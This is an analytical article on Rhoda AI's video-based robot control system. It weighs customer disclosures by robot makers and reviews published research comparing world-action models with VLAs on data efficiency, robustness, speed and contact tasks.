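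Robotics companies sometimes disclose more detail, as Humanoid did about its agreement with the German manufacturer Schaeffler. The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two sites, according to UKTN's *Humanoid signs deal with Schaeffler to deploy thousands of human-like robots* (2026). In Herzogenaurach, the robots will handle boxes in live production. In Schweinfurt, Humanoid will spend three months demonstrating and integrating the robots, then three months on site checking that they can work continuously. Emirates 24/7's *Humanoid signs major deal to deploy wheeled robots at Schaeffler factories* adds that the companies are aiming for thousands of robots by 2032.

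The agreement is useful mainly because outsiders can check it. In July 2027, a reporter can ask Schaeffler whether the robots are still handling boxes in Herzogenaurach. Outsiders can't check Rhoda's component-processing evaluation this way without knowing which company to ask. The agreement doesn't prove that Humanoid's robots work better than Rhoda's, though. When the companies announced it, the first phase was still months away, half of the time in Schweinfurt was set aside for testing, and the target for 2032 was not a firm order.

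Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, has named a customer that already uses its new system. Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026) reported in July that the company's first VLA was working at Brack.Alltron, a large Swiss online retailer. Nomagic said it had roughly halved how often its robots got stuck and called for human help in live operations, but this improvement is hard to judge without the original rate. The retailer's founder, Roland Brack, said the robots could now run autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays. He was already a Nomagic customer and may be inclined to praise his own purchase. Still, Rhoda has not yet offered a named customer describing daily use.

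A named customer can also contradict a robot maker. In early 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that BMW was a commercial customer and that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot was working at the South Carolina plant at any given time, and that it was handling parts outside production hours. This sounded like practice rather than the regular production Adcock had seemed to describe. There is no evidence that Rhoda has exaggerated in this way, but outsiders cannot easily check while its customers remain anonymous.

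Rhoda may not be free to name its customers. Manufacturers often require confidentiality, and they can have good reasons. A manufacturer may not want competitors to learn how it handles parts, or its workers to read about a robot in the news before management has talked to them. It may also not want to be associated with a trial that could fail. Singh told A3 that Rhoda deliberately announces things late because it wants to show only what is ready to be deployed, which could also explain some of the silence.

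Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for the missing numbers. Some customers would object to publishing their cycle times or error rates, but a total across several sites usually wouldn't identify any of them. Without naming any plant, Rhoda could report how many robots customers use for regular work, when the first one started, and how many hours they have run.

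## Does independent research support learning robot control from video?

No outside group appears to have published a test of FutureVision, but several have tested related systems. Their results are fairly good evidence that a video model can learn a task from less robot data than a VLA. There is much weaker evidence that a video model performs better than a VLA when lighting, backgrounds or layouts change. In one large simulated test, a leading VLA beat a well-known video model on five of seven kinds of change.

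Researchers often call these systems world-action models. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines one as a robot controller that starts from a pre-trained video or world model and learns to output actions that match the changes it predicts. FutureVision fits this description, although Rhoda splits the work between two models, while many other developers use one.

### A tenfold saving in simulation

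*mimic-video*, published in December 2025, reports the most striking gain in data efficiency. The robotics company mimic built the system with researchers in Zurich and Berkeley. They added a small action decoder, which works as an inverse dynamics model, to NVIDIA's openly available video model Cosmos-Predict2.

The tenfold figure comes from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. The researchers used 30 of its tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. For comparison, they built a VLA in the style of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and gave it the same kind of decoder and the same data. The video-based decoder matched the VLA's best success rate with a tenth of the demonstrations. With all 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 93.9% of the time, against 85.9% for the VLA. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded 77% of the time.

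The tenfold reduction applies only to training the decoder. The video model was first trained on robot footage, so the result doesn't mean a factory could record one hour instead of ten. The model it was compared with also lacked the broad robot pre-training that the real π0.5 has. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with such pre-training, scored 96.9% on the same tasks, slightly above the video model.

The team then tested two real arms with humanlike hands on tasks that loosely resemble warehouse work. The robot sorted packages after training on about an hour and a half of task recordings, and put a tape measure in a box after training on two and a quarter hours. It succeeded 93% of the time at handing over packages and 72% at packing, compared with 74% and 43% for the best rival model. These are good results for so little task data, especially since the video model used one camera and the rival also used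 wrist cameras. But the rival was a small model trained for a single task, not a VLA, and the video model had already learned from 200 hours of robot footage. The team therefore did not test the tenfold claim on real robots.

The results also provide little evidence about robustness, because the researchers did not deliberately change the lighting or layout. The closest test used four simulated tasks for models trained on recordings of a real robot, so the images looked somewhat different from those in training. The video model's average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 35.4% for the VLA. Video pre-training seems to have helped, but both models failed more often than they succeeded.

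### LingBot-VA on six real tasks

LingBot-VA is closer to FutureVision because its video model is causal. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* describes the system, which Li, Zhang and colleagues built at the robotics company Robbyant. They retrained Wan2.2, an openly available non-causal video generator, as a causal model that also uses the robot's past movements. Like FutureVision, LingBot-VA stores its computations on past frames and replaces its predictions with real footage as the robot moves.

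The researchers compared it on a real robot with π0.5 itself and with Genie-Envisioner, another video-based system. Each model had 50 demonstrations of each task and made 20 attempts from the same starting positions. The number of successes was:

| Task | LingBot-VA | π0.5 | Genie-Envisioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make breakfast | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Pick screws | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Unpack a delivery | 13 | 5 | 0 |
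| Insert tubes | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Fold clothes | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Fold pants | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Total out of 120 | 71 | 47 | 2 |

LingBot-VA's overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance, although it was ahead by only one or two successes in three of the tasks. The scoring may even have favored π0.5. An attempt was supposed to count as a success only if the robot completed every step, but the detailed results show at least one failed step in all 14 of the breakfast attempts counted as successes for π0.5. Without those attempts, π0.5's total would fall to 33 successes.

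π0.5 did better in one respect. When folding clothes, it earned 63% of the available points for completed steps, against 49% for LingBot-VA, which got no further than the first fold in nine of its 20 attempts. Genie-Envisioner's two successes in 120 attempts are also a warning that a video model does not guarantee good control.

Unpacking a delivery is the task most like Rhoda's industrial work. The robot picks up a utility knife, pushes out the blade, passes the knife to its other hand, cuts the seal and opens the lid. LingBot-VA succeeded in 65% of attempts and π0.5 in 25%, so video prediction may well help with cardboard packaging. But a station that failed on about one box in three would be too unreliable for a factory, and the researchers tested separate attempts, not hours of continuous work.

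The breakfast task gives a more realistic estimate of the data saving than LIBERO does. LingBot-VA earned 82% of the available points after 25 demonstrations, while π0.5 earned 73% after 50, so the video model needed less than half as much task data to do as well. In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated set of 50 two-arm tasks, its lead over π0.5 shrank from ten percentage points with five demonstrations per task to about three with 50. It never matched π0.5 there when π0.5 had twice as many demonstrations. Compared with a fully trained VLA, a saving of around half seems more believable than one of nine-tenths.

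LingBot-VA's broad pre-training also included about 16,000 hours of robot data. When Li and colleagues skipped that stage and trained Wan2.2 directly on the RoboTwin tasks, the success rate fell from 92% to 81%. Internet video gave the model a strong start, but robot data from other tasks still helped a lot. This counts against Rhoda's argument that internet video can largely replace such data.

In RoboTwin scenes with varied objects and layouts, LingBot-VA succeeded 91% of the time and π0.5 77%. Both models had trained on 25,000 demonstrations from similarly varied scenes. The results are useful evidence that LingBot-VA, the video model, learned more from varied training, but they don't show how well either model would handle unfamiliar kinds of variation.

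One result supports Rhoda's choice of a causal model. A non-causal version of LingBot-VA scored 81% in RoboTwin, compared with 93% for the causal version. The non-causal version's videos also contained physically inconsistent motion.

### A causal model trained from scratch

The same company published a successor in July 2026, four months after Rhoda's launch. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the causal model from scratch on internet images and video, then added robot recordings and first-person footage of people using their hands. They call Rhoda's DVA "closely aligned" with their design because neither is converted from an ordinary video generator.

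LingBot-VA 2.0 learned four real tabletop tasks from 20 demonstrations each: sorting fruit, collecting pens, tidying a drawer and arranging objects on a plate. One model handled all four tasks and beat both π0.5 and the first LingBot-VA overall, but the researchers do not give the number of attempts. In RoboTwin, its average score was 93.6%, compared with 92.2% for the original. Version 2.0 also had more data and a new way of encoding images, so this small gain cannot be credited to training from scratch alone.

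The new image encoding probably mattered a good deal. Most video generators compress each frame to preserve its appearance. The new encoder is also designed to preserve what the objects are and how they move. In a smaller model, switching to it raised RoboTwin success from 78% to 87% in plain scenes and from 76% to 83% in varied ones.

Zhang and colleagues also show the robot handling objects on a moving conveyor belt, the most factory-like scene in their paper. In another demonstration, which closely resembles Rhoda's one-shot sorting test, the robot watches a person perform a task and then copies it with combinations of objects and plates that were not in its task training. Like Rhoda, the researchers give no success rates for these demonstrations, so they show that the robot can do the tasks but not how often it succeeds.

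### Keeping the inverse dynamics model separate

The closest parallel to Rhoda's division of labor is VERA, a system that *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* introduced in May 2026. The researchers trained VERA's video planner further on robot footage, though they describe their approach as leaving it "as-is". This training included no information about the robot's commands, so the same planner could work with both a robot arm and a robotic hand.

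Their inverse dynamics model first learns how each small change in the robot's commands moves every point in the camera image:

δ*p* = *J*(*p*, *o*) δ*a*

Here *o* is the current image, δ*a* is a small change in the commands, δ*p* is the resulting shift of the point *p*, and *J* is the relationship the model learns. To follow a predicted video, the system measures how the points move between frames, then solves for the single change in commands that best fits all those shifts.

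In a simulated test with a robot arm, VERA succeeded 94% of the time. With the same video planner but a more conventional converter, which predicts commands directly from two images, it never succeeded. Rhoda presents its own converter, an inverse dynamics model, as the easy part, needing only about ten hours of data. That may be true of Rhoda's design, but the VERA results show that a robot with a poor converter can fail even when the video plan is good.

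On simple instructions for a real arm, such as pushing or picking up an object, VERA succeeded 60% of the time. π0.5 succeeded 30% of the time, often failing because it chose the wrong object. DreamZero, a model that predicts video and actions together, reached 90%. VERA outperformed both models on harder instructions, such as pushing the button that matched the color of a wrench, and on finding a button hidden behind a wall. The researchers also changed the lighting, cameras and object positions in a setup that was not in VERA's training data. They reported that VERA was robust to these changes but did not measure how much each one affected it.

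VERA's failures on the simple tasks mostly came from converting video into movement. The predicted videos showed the job done correctly, but the arm did not follow them accurately. In *mimic-video*, by contrast, the weak point was prediction. The simulated robot succeeded almost every time when the decoder received footage of what actually happened next instead of a prediction. Improving the video model alone may therefore not fix an unreliable robot.

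The VERA researchers also cite Rhoda's technical post as encouraging evidence that the approach can work in real deployments. The citation suggests that other researchers are interested, but it doesn't independently confirm Rhoda's claims because they relied on Rhoda's own account.

### Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and lighting

*Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) makes the broadest early claim of robustness, reporting strong generalization to unseen objects, backgrounds and tasks in simulation and on real robots. Its system, Video Policy, generates a video of the robot's behavior and derives the robot's actions from that video. It outperformed conventional behavior cloning, in which a model copies recorded movements without predicting video.

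The researchers found that success depended closely on the generated video, and that footage without recorded robot actions helped with new tasks. *Video Generators are Robot Policies* describes tasks for which the robot was trained only on video, with no action data. This supports Rhoda's argument that video can partly replace training on robot actions. But behavior cloning is easier to beat than a large VLA, which also brings broad pre-training to a new scene.

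*LIBERO-Plus* (October 2025) is a better test. It takes the LIBERO tasks and changes one aspect at a time, such as the lighting or the camera's position. In the standard test, a model learns only from the original demonstrations and then attempts 10,030 altered episodes. Most of the VLAs tested at first were brittle. Almost all of them ignored the instructions, and some seemed to replay memorized movements without using what the camera showed. These results support Rhoda's criticism of VLAs.

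The criticism fits newer VLAs less well. In August 2026, *Faster-WAM* (2026) brought together published LIBERO-Plus results, including these success rates in percent:

| What changed | π0 (VLA) | π0.5 (VLA) | LingBot-VA (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 81.4 | 94.6 | 53.1 |
| Camera position | 13.8 | 75.4 | 40.9 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 96.9 | 82.3 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 85.7 | 76.2 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 89.7 | 64.4 |
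| Robot's starting position | 6.0 | 77.5 | 83.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Overall | 53.6 | 85.7 | 69.5 |

π0.5, a VLA, succeeded in almost 97% of the episodes with altered lighting, well ahead of the video model LingBot-VA, although Singh said at the launch that VLAs fail when the lighting changes. π0.5 also did better when objects moved, which is closer to the changing layouts in Rhoda's release. LingBot-VA's clearest advantage was in starting from an unusual arm position, which could be useful after an interrupted grasp but was not the ability Rhoda emphasized.

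Video models' fragility seems to come partly from how they encode images, which developers can change. In *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026), a plain video-based model succeeded in 94% of episodes with altered lighting but only 62% with a new background and 51% with a new camera position. Models that also used general-purpose image features averaged 82%. The new encoder in LingBot-VA 2.0 also suggests that encoding is part of the problem.

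By the autumn, the best video-based models had caught up. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports one that reached 87.8% overall, about two points above π0.5, without large-scale pre-training on robot data. It gained most when the robot's starting position, the instruction or the image noise changed. π0.5 stayed slightly ahead on new backgrounds, and *ΔWAM* says its method does not by itself solve changed viewpoints or large rearrangements of the scene. Moving the bins around at a workstation would be that kind of rearrangement.

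*Flex-π* (2026) suggests that video pre-training lets a model become robust with far less robot data. One rival VLA had about 38,100 hours of pre-training data, 76 times as much as the video-based Flex-π. Without that data, the VLA scored 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus, around ten points below Flex-π. A VLA can also become robust if its developer can afford enough recordings. Needing less robot data is a commercial advantage for companies like Rhoda, but these results do not show that VLAs cannot work outside the laboratory.

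Flex-π can output actions with or without generating the future video. Generating the video helped when the layout, instruction, starting position or image noise changed. Skipping it worked better when the camera, lighting or background changed, probably because the model predicts less accurately in a scene that looks unfamiliar and the bad prediction misleads the robot. FutureVision derives its movements from its predicted video, so it has no obvious way to skip generating it.

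*Flex-π* and *ΔWAM* compare systems that differ in many ways. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) better isolates the effect of future prediction by adding it to a VLA and keeping the rest of the setup comparable. Prediction improved overall performance and robustness to visual changes. In long RoboTwin tasks with unfamiliar variation, the gain was between 1.3 and 3.7 percentage points. However, some versions lost up to 2.9 points when the wording of instructions changed, and prediction helped little in tasks where the robot mainly had to react to what it currently saw. These results suggest that future prediction helps modestly.

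LIBERO-Plus scores should be read with care because the test is now public and developers can train for it. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) excluded one model from its comparison because the model's developers had fine-tuned it on LIBERO-Plus before reporting a score. Its tasks are also all short and simulated. This research rarely uses industrial hardware, although *One from Infinity* (2026) includes tests of 20 runs on a FANUC CRX-10iA, an arm made for factories. None of the mimic, LingBot or VERA tests took place in a working plant or included a reported run lasting hours.

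### Slow predictions and difficult contact

Generating video still takes much more computing than running a VLA. According to *ResWAM* (2026), LingBot-VA and two other video-based models each use at least 65 times as much computing per prediction as the paper's own compact model. π0.5, a VLA, uses less than five times as much as the compact model, so the video models need roughly 14 times as much computing as the VLA. The compact model takes 92 milliseconds per prediction and is more than ten times faster than models that generate video in several steps.

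The first LingBot-VA took about half a second per loop. LingBot-VA 2.0 initially took 927 milliseconds, which its developers cut to 142 by shortening the video generation and rewriting much of the software. Each prediction produces 32 commands, so they describe this as a control rate of 225 times per second, but the robot gets a new prediction only about seven times per second.

Letting the robot move while the model computes can also make it fail more often. In a simple version of this method, LingBot-VA's success in RoboTwin dropped from 92% to 74%, and from 90% to 33% on tasks with three stages, because the model was continuing from its own outdated predictions. When the researchers had it first predict the result of the movement already under way, overall success recovered to 90%. Rhoda's leapfrog inference has to solve the same problem. Its long decanting video suggests that it does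 so well enough for that task, but a comparison like this one would show how much the extra speed reduces accuracy.

LingBot-VA, which predicts video, handled contact better than the lack of force information in video would suggest. In the tube task, it grasped 56 of 60 tubes and inserted 47, while π0.5 grasped 57 but inserted only 38. Predicting video apparently did not make the robot worse at this fairly precise fit, and may have helped. Still, nearly one in six of the tubes LingBot-VA grasped did not go in, and Li and colleagues suggest adding touch, force and sound for tasks with complicated contact. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* says more firmly that VERA cannot reason about force from camera images alone. VERA's converter also becomes less accurate when very little in the picture moves, as happens when a robot presses two rigid parts together.

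Li and colleagues warn that a model with a long history may become too used to the usual order of events and may do badly if someone undoes part of its work. On a factory floor, a worker could accidentally do this by putting a finished item back in the wrong tray.

### Was Rhoda first?

In its technical post, Rhoda AI claims to be the first to pre-train a causal video model from scratch for robot control and the first to generate fully denoised video while controlling a robot in real time.

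The closest earlier systems, Mimic's model and the first LingBot-VA, adapted existing video generators, and LingBot-VA 2.0 came after the post, so none of them disproves the claim about training from scratch. GR-2, from 2024, is a more serious challenge. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* lists it among models that learn video, language and actions together, and its developers at ByteDance trained it to predict internet video before teaching it to control a robot. Like a language model, it also works from past to future. Rhoda might argue that GR-2 differs in scale or in how it uses the video to choose actions, but that would narrow the claim. It is safer to say that Rhoda was among the first to build a robot controller this way.

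The other claim depends on how video generators work. They usually start with random noise and remove it in steps until a clear picture appears. Mimic's model and LingBot-VA both save time by stopping early and working out the movements from an unfinished video, so neither contradicts Rhoda's claim. DreamZero might, because its paper, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, reported real-time control in February 2026, a month before Rhoda's post. Zhang and colleagues say that DreamZero removes the noise from video and actions in a single shared process. If both finish together, the robot has a complete video by the time it moves. Whether Rhoda was first would then depend on when its system began working and on what each team counts as fully denoised.

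Finishing the video may not improve a robot's performance. In one set of simulated tests, mimic's model did best on average when its video was still pure noise, probably because flaws in the finished video caused errors in the decoder. LingBot-VA scored 92.9% in RoboTwin with either 15 or 25 steps of noise removal. The clearest benefit of finishing the video is that engineers can inspect it, but this requires extra computing for every prediction Rhoda's system makes.
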